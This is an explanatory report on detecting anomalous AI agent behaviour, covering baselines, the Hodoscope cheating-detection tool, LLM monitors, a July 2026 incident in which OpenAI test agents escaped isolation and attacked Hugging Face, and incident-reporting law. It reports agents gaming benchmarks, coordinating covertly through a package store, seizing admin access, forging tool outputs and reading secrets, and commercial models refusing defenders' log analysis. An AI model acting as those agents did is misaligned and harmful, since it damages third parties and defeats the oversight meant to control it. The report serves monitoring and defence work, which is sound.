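Many companies already have software that learns employees' habits and flags departures from them. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, 78% included AI agents and other machine identities in their definition of insider risk, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). Exabeam, which sells such software, has extended it to agents. Its *Seeing the Invisible* lists alerts for the first use of a tool and for high-risk activity after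 working hours from a new location.

Downloading files at 3 a.m. is unusual for an employee, but an agent may work at any hour. An agent can also do a month of clerical work in ten minutes, and its activity depends on its assignments. Suppose an employee opens 36, 44, 40, 38 and 42 files on five successive days. The mean is 40, and an alarm set at three standard deviations above the mean goes off at 49 files. An agent with varied tasks opens 3, 5,000, 12, 800 and 40 files over the same period. Its mean is 1,171, and the same rule puts the alarm at nearly 7,000 files, so the agent could copy 6,000 confidential files in a day without triggering it. A stricter limit would flag the agent whenever it was assigned a large job.

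Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* points out that an agent may also legitimately use a system that the person who gave it the task never touches. Some agents exist too briefly to establish a pattern of normal behavior. A software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. In such a case, the security team may see the network traffic but not know which agent produced it.

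Agents can also distort the baselines of the people they work for. Nudge Security found that many agents use the credentials of the employee who set them up, so the logs attribute the agent's actions to the employee. If a sales manager's agent reads customer records all night, the software may raise a false alarm about the manager. If the agent does this every night, the software starts to treat it as normal, and a thief with the manager's password can read the records unnoticed. Giving each agent its own identity would solve this part of the problem.

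These objections apply less to an agent with one narrow job. An inventory agent that opens the payroll database should trigger an alert, and a first-time-use rule like Exabeam's would catch it. MSSP Alert reports that Exabeam builds baselines for agents with the methods it developed over a decade for people. However, it also reports that generic thresholds create noise because each customer's agents behave differently.

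Many companies seem unsure where to set such baselines. In November 2026, the security company Abnormal AI reported that 46% of security professionals rated themselves "not at all effective" at establishing normal behaviour for agents. According to IT Brew, which gives the figure as 43.6%, the survey covered 525 people at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. About two in five respondents considered their organisations very or extremely effective. Only about half had baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins.

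Abnormal AI has an interest in these results because it sells behavioural detection. It also launched a suite of AI security products in September 2026, as ITPro's *Abnormal AI taps new CMO in fresh growth drive* reports. The respondents rated themselves, and nobody tested their detectors. Some answers are hard to reconcile. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people, possibly because these identities include service accounts, which may only run the same backup every night.

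Just over half of the survey's respondents said their organisations usually needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve a behavioural anomaly of any kind. At four hours each, the 57 daily alerts in the example above would occupy about 28 people working eight-hour days. The obstacles respondents mentioned most often were false positives and the difficulty of defining normal behaviour.

### Finding behaviour nobody had thought to look for

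If a company cannot define normal behaviour for an agent, it can still compare one group of sessions with another. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, present a tool that does this. It does not decide whether an action is bad, but shows a person where one group of agents acts differently from the others. The groups might be different models doing the same tasks, or one model doing different tasks. The tool works in five steps:

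1. Split every session into single actions, such as one command or one file edit.
2. Have a language model summarise each action and its apparent purpose in two short lines, leaving out names of files and projects. Two agents that search for a function in different programs should get nearly the same summary.
3. Turn the summaries into embeddings, as Anthropic's Clio does with conversations, and place them on a flat map where similar actions are close together.
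4. Estimate how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, and colour the areas where one group is overrepresented.
5. Let a reviewer click on points in those areas and read the original actions.

For group g and a point p on the map, the measure in step 4 is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − average of f(p) over the other groups

where f is the density of a group's actions at that point. Suppose 8% of one model's actions fall in a small area, compared with 0%, 1% and 2% for three other models. The difference is 8 − 1 = 7 percentage points, so the area stands out. An area with 30% of every model's actions has a difference of zero, however busy it is.

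An isolation forest detects rare points, so it could miss an agent that cheats the same way hundreds of times, because the repeated behavior forms a dense cluster. Hodoscope can find the cluster unless the other groups have it too.

#### The flaw in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark that removes the code from a software library and asks an agent to write it again. Zhong and colleagues compared the actions of all the models they had records for. On the map for MiniMax-M2.5, a Chinese model, a cluster of commands that read the project's history stood out. The benchmark's builders had left earlier versions of each library in that history, so the agent could find and copy the original code.

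After Zhong and colleagues reported the flaw, the benchmark's maintainers removed the history and tested the models again.

| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

These scores are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the test used 16 libraries. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five of its eight successes and the other models lost only two each, so chance could explain part of the smaller drops. There is further evidence for the two MiniMax models, which both took more than three times as long once they could no longer copy the answers.

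#### How much reading it saves

Zhong and colleagues also tested the tool on two known problems. ImpossibleBench contains coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, for example by changing the tests. The other problem was an early evaluation of the model iQuest-Coder on the benchmark SWE-bench, which had left future fixes visible in the project history. Only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions exploited this, but they formed a visible cluster. In all three cases, the researchers made each discovery in less than ten minutes and read at most 12 actions to do so.

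The tool can also rank the actions for a reviewer. It favors areas of the map where the groups differ, while still selecting actions from across the map. The next table shows the average number of actions a reviewer had to read to reach the first confirmed case of cheating.

| Test | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Standard outlier detector | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
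| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 20 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 87 | 29 |

The tool reduced the work by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with reading at random. The method's central idea, comparing groups, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two cases, looking where the target model's own actions were densest was almost enough. Without the summaries, the reviewer on SWE-bench had to read 31 actions instead of 3, probably because the map then grouped actions by project instead of purpose. Cheaper language models worked about as well as the better ones for the summaries and embeddings.

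These figures hold only if there is something to find and the reviewer recognises it. A company checking its own agents does not know when to stop looking, and finding no suspicious clusters is weak evidence that its agents behave well. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the tool works less well when all groups misbehave equally, and that a fault in a single session may not form a cluster. Many differences are also harmless, such as when one model tends to use a different method to find bugs.

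Hodoscope would have some difficulty detecting the copied catalogue, because it summarises actions one at a time. Each of the 100 calls would look like an ordinary request for a page of inventory, and only their number might stand out. Hodoscope is better suited to periodic reviews, for example after a company changes the model behind its agents and wants to see what the new one does differently.

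### Language models as judges

The second stage of Google's detector depends on a language model's judgement. Companies already rely on such judgement in real attacks. For example, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used language-model triage in the intrusion of July 2026. But a model can miss the importance of the evidence it reads. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the commands that exploited the history in SWE-bench, it called the command "a routine investigation step". It recognised the cheating only after they gave it a report describing the problem.

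Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, *AutoMonitor-Bench*. They collected 1,505 pairs of responses to the same tasks, one showing misbehaviour and the other harmless, and asked 22 language models to judge each response. The models' miss rates, the share of misbehaviour they failed to flag, ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. A few, including GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, balanced the two fairly well.

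The results depended on the kind of misbehaviour:

- Judges missed the fewest safety and permission violations, such as help with a harmful request or insecure code.
- They missed many cases of sycophancy and bias, in which a hint in the prompt had led a model to a wrong answer, but seldom raised false alarms about them.
- For specification gaming, which means exploiting a loophole in a task instead of doing it, both error rates were moderate and varied widely between judges.

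Asking judges to quote evidence for their verdicts made them miss fewer safety violations but raise far more false alarms. A judge that must quote something may find incriminating evidence in harmless text. The explanation that Google's service attaches to a finding therefore does not prove that the verdict is right.

The benchmark is an imperfect guide to such services. Many of its samples are answers to questions rather than long agent sessions, and the tests mostly used inexpensive models, which newer ones have surpassed. Half of the samples show misbehaviour, far more than an operator would expect, so false alarms matter much more in practice than on the benchmark. If the language model in the earlier two-stage example wrongly confirmed 20% of harmless sessions instead of 5%, the analyst would get 200 false alerts a day and precision would fall from about 13% to 3.5%.

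Training a judge on known misbehaviour does not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code. Its miss rate for that kind of code fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in coding tasks. After training on all the categories together, it still missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training.

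Examples in the prompt can help weaker judges. Zhong and colleagues added six cheating actions that Hodoscope had uncovered, with explanations, to the instructions of four judges. The AUROC of GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.619 to 0.684 and that of GPT-4.1 from 0.679 to 0.712. GPT-5.4-nano barely changed. The strongest judge, GPT-5.4-mini, got worse. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the examples made it focus on those particular actions and miss others it would otherwise have detected.

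## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed warning signs since May and had investigated two alerts in the two weeks before the break-in. Each time, someone had to decide what the signal meant, whom to tell and whether to stop the test.

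The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a program through a specific flaw. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It ran the test in an isolated environment without direct internet access, but the agents could still install software from Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI hosted itself. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards was also involved.

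Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The full set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these as a task that a model had solved before. They looked for ways to cheat on the unsolved tasks instead of giving up, which eventually led them to Hugging Face.

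### Messages between agents in May

On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory, a package store, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed disallowed internet access.

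OpenAI does not say what the team concluded or whom it told. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or its significance in early July, about six weeks later. Also on 26 May, agents used leaked access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, and it does not mention warning Hugging Face at the time.

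The delay mattered because OpenAI was still training models in this environment. Training rewards an agent for a correct result, so it can reinforce cheating that works. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. According to this summary, OpenAI began training the persistent model on 11 June, and the model had access to Artifactory and the messages that earlier models had left there. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs behind this model. If OpenAI had closed the message board in response to the May observation, the model would at least have trained without that channel.

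### The port sweep of 27 June

On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep in OpenAI's research environment. A port sweep tries many connection points on a network to see which respond, and intruders often run one before an attack. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for one another and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

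The alert was accurate, and the responders correctly identified its source. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but the sweep may have seemed normal once the staff had traced it to ExploitGym, because people expect a hacking test to look like hacking. Whether it was normal depended on the target. The test involved probing the program named in the task, not sweeping the company's research network. A list of the systems that each task allowed an agent to touch would have been a useful baseline.

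More seriously, the responders also missed that agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. The agents kept using this access until 4 July. The responders knew about the message board, but more than a week later, either this information had not reached the leaders in charge of incident response or they had not understood its importance.

### The outage of 5 July

Late on 4 July, Artifactory stopped working because of the agents' heavy use. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken control of the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version early on 6 July. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

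The agents had held administrator access for nearly nine days, and OpenAI discovered this only because the agents overloaded the system. If they had sent less traffic, they might have kept their access longer.

The repairs dealt with Artifactory's known weaknesses, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. But OpenAI had not changed the models or removed the impossible tasks. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming, an agent reached the internet again. By 16:01 agents had started a new message board. JFrog knew about the software flaw by then, but OpenAI's incident-response leaders still did not clearly understand what the agents had been using the store for.

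### The break-in and the alert of 19 July

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, about nine a minute. Roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

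Agents took credentials from the first Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, 11 July. By the time the attack ended on Monday, they had run commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to hold material from ExploitGym and a related benchmark, according to a Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

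OpenAI reports no alert from its own systems during these days. Artifactory normally supplies software packages, so a simple count of new entries written there by agents might have revealed the board within hours.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

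At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests about accounts and permissions from roles associated with Artifactory. Responders linked them to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself. These agents ran on a different internal model from the earlier agents, but had found and reused material those agents left behind.

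Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

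In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the August report, however, the alert of 19 July concerned a second attack, on OpenAI's own infrastructure, that had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of its role in the break-in only because the investigation of the second attack uncovered the stolen credentials and Hugging Face recognised them.

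### How Hugging Face triages its alerts

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an anomaly-detection system in which a language model separates real signals from everyday noise in security telemetry. Correlating several signals then revealed the attack.

As in Google's two-stage detector, a first scan flags unusual events and a language model then judges which of them need attention. Triage systems of this kind generally also correlate the remaining events, grouping those that share a server, an account or a short period of time, and then give each group a severity level. They page a staff member about high-severity groups and put low-severity ones in a queue.

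Correlation can turn several weak signals into a strong one. Suppose a server opens a file it normally ignores, its account requests new credentials, and it contacts an unfamiliar website. Each of these events occurs in 80% of intrusions but also on 2% of ordinary days, and an intrusion affects a given server on one day in 100,000. If the events are otherwise independent, the odds of an intrusion after k of them are

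odds = (1 / 99,999) × (0.80 / 0.02)ᵏ

One event alone gives a probability of 0.04%, two give 1.6% and all three give 39%. A system that rates each event separately would raise three low-severity alerts, although together they would justify waking somebody up. The independence assumption is again the weak point, because a routine software update can cause all three events at once. A language model with access to the update records could identify this cause, which a simple count of alerts would not reveal.

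### Two accounts of the same detection

On 27 July, the company published a much longer account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its explanation of the detection sounds less favourable as summarised by the IT firm noze in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Several layers of security produced signals, including the system that collects logs from across the company. But during the attack, nobody put these signals together, and the alerts were not given the severity they deserved.

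The two accounts are compatible if correlation did reveal the attack, but too late. The first explains how the attack was detected, and the second why detection took so long. The first statement supports this reading, because the improvements it lists include a change that lets Hugging Face page a responder within minutes of a high-severity signal on any day of the week. This suggests that alerts over the weekend of 11 and 12 July had not reached a person quickly enough. The later account also deserves more weight on this point, because Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack by then and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own failure.

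Agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday. At 22:43, by noze's account, they used a stolen credential to gain administrator access to several groups of servers. A responder paged at the first command would have had about six and a half hours to prevent that access. An alert that waited until Monday morning was too late to prevent it, although the security team did cut the agents' network access that day.

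Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which led nowhere. These failures gave detectors more chances to notice the intrusion, but they also made the few successful steps harder to find. The agents also communicated through ordinary public websites, so a search for connections to known malicious addresses would have found little.

After the alert, Hugging Face also used language models to analyse the attack records, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but these refused to process real attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This model also helped to decode what the agents had hidden. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found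 only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Replacing only those would have left the rest usable. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test an open-weight model that they can run themselves before they need it.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues give the best outside view of the agents' behaviour. They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Early accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face had instead described an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions.

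They also found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack soon joined in. Comparing these agents with one another, as Hodoscope would, might therefore have revealed little. The attack would have stood out as an anomaly only against a baseline from outside the group, such as earlier runs or the rules of the task. The rapid spread also means that responders who find one agent misusing a shared channel should assume that others with access to it are doing the same.

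The investigation was only partly independent. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on records OpenAI supplied, including about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and the investigators changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from the company. They state that, apart from the removals they disclose, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but METR (2026) estimates that they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

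The investigation's agreed scope is a greater limitation for the history of the alerts. It covered the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies as excluded. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims, so the account of what OpenAI's staff noticed in May, June and July comes from OpenAI alone. Hugging Face's account of its own detection also lacks independent confirmation, as noze points out.

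### Detection, triage or authority

OpenAI's detection had serious gaps. Its tools raised no known alert when agents took control of Artifactory on 26 June, or when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the text in which the model reasons before acting), but had used them mainly on internal coding agents and much less on research tests like this one.

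By 27 June, OpenAI's staff had enough evidence to justify stopping the test. They knew that supposedly isolated agents were leaving messages for one another and moving through the network. The main failure was in triage. Responders found a correct explanation for each signal, first a hacking test and then a flaw in a package store, but nobody with overall responsibility considered the signals together and asked why agents kept getting past OpenAI's limits.

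A lack of authority is harder to establish. OpenAI's account does not suggest that anyone overruled the on-call staff on 27 June, who themselves advised letting the test continue. They seem to have needed a clearer rule about what should stop a test more than the power to stop one. The decision to resume on 7 July is a better example of failed authority. Someone who knew only about a software flaw could reasonably have approved a restart once it was fixed, but knowing about the message board as well would have given them reason to ask what the agents would do next.

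Alerts from a hacking test are hard to interpret, and interrupting research for every one would be disruptive. OpenAI says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but only with the benefit of hindsight. This is a fair defence of the team that saw a few odd messages in May, but a much weaker one of the restart in July, which came two days after responders had found that agents controlled a service used across the research environment.

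### A rule to pause after 30 minutes

OpenAI now monitors the chains of thought of its most advanced models during training and evaluation. The monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to bypass security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them day or night. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on ending tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

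Under the rule, a test should stop after an alert unless somebody can show that the alert is false, whereas in June somebody had to make a case for stopping the test. The number of unnecessary pauses depends on how quickly staff can dismiss false alerts. Suppose they receive 40 alerts a week, two of them about real problems, and can dismiss 80% of the 38 false ones in time to avoid a pause. They would pause about ten tests a week, eight of them unnecessarily. This would be acceptable if each pause lasted an hour or two, but if each one delayed a large training run by days, staff would be under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly.

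The rule's effect also depends on the definition of "false positive". The port sweep of 27 June really happened, so under a strict definition the staff would have had to pause the test. But security teams often use a looser definition that includes alerts about real but harmless activity. Under that definition, the staff could have let the test continue, because they had a seemingly harmless explanation for the sweep.

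The rule might have helped more on 19 July. It allows 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 to reach a decision, so OpenAI would have had to pause the test by 13:03 UTC, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. However, the rule may not have applied, because the alert came from a conventional security tool and OpenAI describes the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring.

A decision to pause is also useful only if staff can carry it out. In July, OpenAI's staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs within hours of the alert, but they did not report until 23 July that all work with the persistent model's family was shut down. Six days later, they found and shut down another version. OpenAI is therefore developing tools that can halt every test of a given kind or every test that uses a given type of agent.

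Other changes address the failure to connect signals. A new protocol will set severity levels for model misbehaviour and define who must join the response, who can pause work and who can approve a restart. Its triggers include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which staff saw in May and June. OpenAI is also adding tripwires. A typical tripwire is a fake password that no legitimate program has any reason to use, so even a single use is strong evidence of a problem and the alarm should produce few false positives.

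Many of these measures were still in development when OpenAI described them in August.

### Would the new monitoring have raised the alarm earlier?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. There are good reasons to think it would have flagged something. The agents' reasoning was often explicit about cheating, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had little interest in disguising it. More than 50 agents joined the new board within a few hours. Even if a monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each agent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alert would have been over 99%.

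But the claim was made in hindsight, which OpenAI acknowledges has made its reviews better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If OpenAI also used those lessons to improve the monitor, the incident is no longer a fair test of it. A better test would use a different kind of misbehaviour that the monitor's developers had not seen.

OpenAI has not published a false positive rate either. Wijk and colleagues report that the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Even a 1% rate would therefore mean hundreds of false alerts, and staff might start to treat a real alert the way they treated the port sweep.

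The records that monitors check may also be unreliable. Greenblatt reports that agents deliberately produced false tool outputs in over 7% of the transcripts the investigators received, by running one command while appearing to run another. All of these were small tests and easy to notice. OpenAI, however, says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received, but OpenAI has not explained the difference. If agents got better at disguising their commands, a monitor that checked only their apparent actions could miss an attack.

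The main uncertainty is whether paging someone earlier would have led to a pause. The next table shows how long before the break-in OpenAI could have acted on each sign, measured to when credentials were obtained from the first Hugging Face server.

| Sign of trouble | Did OpenAI notice it at the time? | Time before the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access, late May | Yes, an internal team | About 46 days |
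| Port sweep, 27 June | Yes, through an alert | 14 days |
| Outage and takeover of Artifactory, 5 July | Yes, through an alert | 5 days |
| Internet access after the rebuild, 8 July | No known alert | 3 days |
| New message board, 8 July | No known alert | 2.5 days |
| Page from the present monitoring system | Hypothetical | More than 1 day, by OpenAI's estimate |

OpenAI's staff had already received two alerts before the new system would have paged them on 9 or 10 July. That page would have been more useful than the earlier alerts if it had quoted the agents' plans and if the 30-minute rule had applied. Without such a rule, responders could again have traced the alert to a hacking test and let the test continue.

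## When an anomaly must be recorded and reported

OpenAI's staff themselves decided how to respond to the port sweep in June, and OpenAI later chose how much to publish about the intrusion. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have begun to limit some of this discretion by requiring companies to report certain events to the authorities. Each law defines a reportable incident, mostly by the harm it causes, and companies don't have to report anomalies that fall outside that definition.

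### One anomaly under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and dispatching ambulances. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, has different duties from the deployer, which uses it.

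Suppose an ambulance service uses a high-risk system to rank emergency calls. The telephone network changes how it compresses sound, and the system starts to misunderstand older callers. It used to rate 30% of calls from people over 75 as urgent and now rates only 20% that way. Once the Act fully applies, this anomaly would pass through five sets of duties:

1. Logging (Article 12). The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. The provider mostly decides what to record. The Act prescribes a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places.
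2. Robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The system must remain suitably accurate and cope with errors and faults. The provider has to declare its accuracy in the instructions for use, which gives the ambulance service a baseline. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning.
3. Monitoring by the deployer (Article 26). The ambulance service must monitor the system as the instructions describe and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, which is the national regulator.
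4. Monitoring by the provider (Article 72). The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. It may find that other ambulance services have the same problem.
5. Incident reports (Article 73). If the fault leads to a serious incident, the provider must report it to the authority of the country where it happened.

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A fall from 30% to 20% does not meet this definition by itself. The same fault becomes reportable if a caller with a heart attack waits an hour and dies as a result. Even without a death, it may be reportable if the lower ratings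 amount to unlawful age discrimination.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after somebody becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, where a suspected link to the system is enough to require a report, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if a full one follows.

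The time limit runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, which could cause disputes. Suppose the ambulance service, as deployer, learns on 4 March that a patient has died because of a faulty ranking, but does not tell the provider until 10 March. The provider has until 14 March to report if the deployer's awareness counts, but until 20 March if only its own does. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider immediately, but a contract between them should also name a person to call.

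The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, has separate fields for the date of the incident, the time it was detected and the date the company realised it was reportable. A company can fill in the last field only if it records its decisions about alerts as well as the alerts.

Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Engineers should therefore save the faulty version, its settings and its logs before they repair or replace anything.

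None of these articles sets a threshold, a false positive rate or a detection method. An ambulance service that follows instructions to check only average accuracy might comply with Article 26 and still miss the change among older callers.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed much of this. Technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were not ready on time.

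| Duty | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Logging, robustness and deployer monitoring (Articles 12, 15 and 26), for sensitive uses such as ambulance dispatch | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Provider monitoring and serious-incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Formally 2 August 2026, but with little practical effect yet |
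| Incident reports on the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Another provision exempts systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. The most natural reading is that nobody yet has to file a report under Article 73, but the amendment does not say so explicitly, and a cautious provider might report a death anyway.

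Under the exemption, if the provider sold the first copy of its dispatch system in 2026, it can keep selling the same design after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, so a public ambulance service could wait nearly four years for these protections.

Guidance is also incomplete. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents, which presents Article 73 as a way to detect risks early. That aim fits poorly with a duty that usually begins after someone has been harmed. Before the postponement, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The amendment gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the provider's monitoring plan.

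It also changes who receives some reports. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will generally report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. An independent company that builds its dispatch system on somebody else's model will report to the national authority.

### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models, have a separate duty. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". This duty has no deadline in days.

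The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI supplies the numbers. Under its ninth commitment, a company that signs the code agrees to send the AI Office a first report within

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights,
- ten days for a death,
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

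It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports should cover the chain of events, the root cause and any related near misses the company found in its monitoring. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission adopted a form for these reports on 4 November 2025.

The code is voluntary, and a company that does not sign it can show compliance with Article 55 in another way. The 2026 amendment describes such codes as having limited legal effect. The code is still broader than Article 73, because under its category for cybersecurity breaches a company may have to report an attack before anyone has been hurt.

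### California's critical safety incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
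- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Stealing a model's weights without hurting anyone would not trigger a report under the first category, although few events matter more to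 a developer's security staff.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Failure to report can cost a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

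The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers submit it confidentially through a channel described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The California Legislature exempted these reports from public records requests, but from 2027 Cal OES must give lawmakers and the governor an anonymised annual summary.

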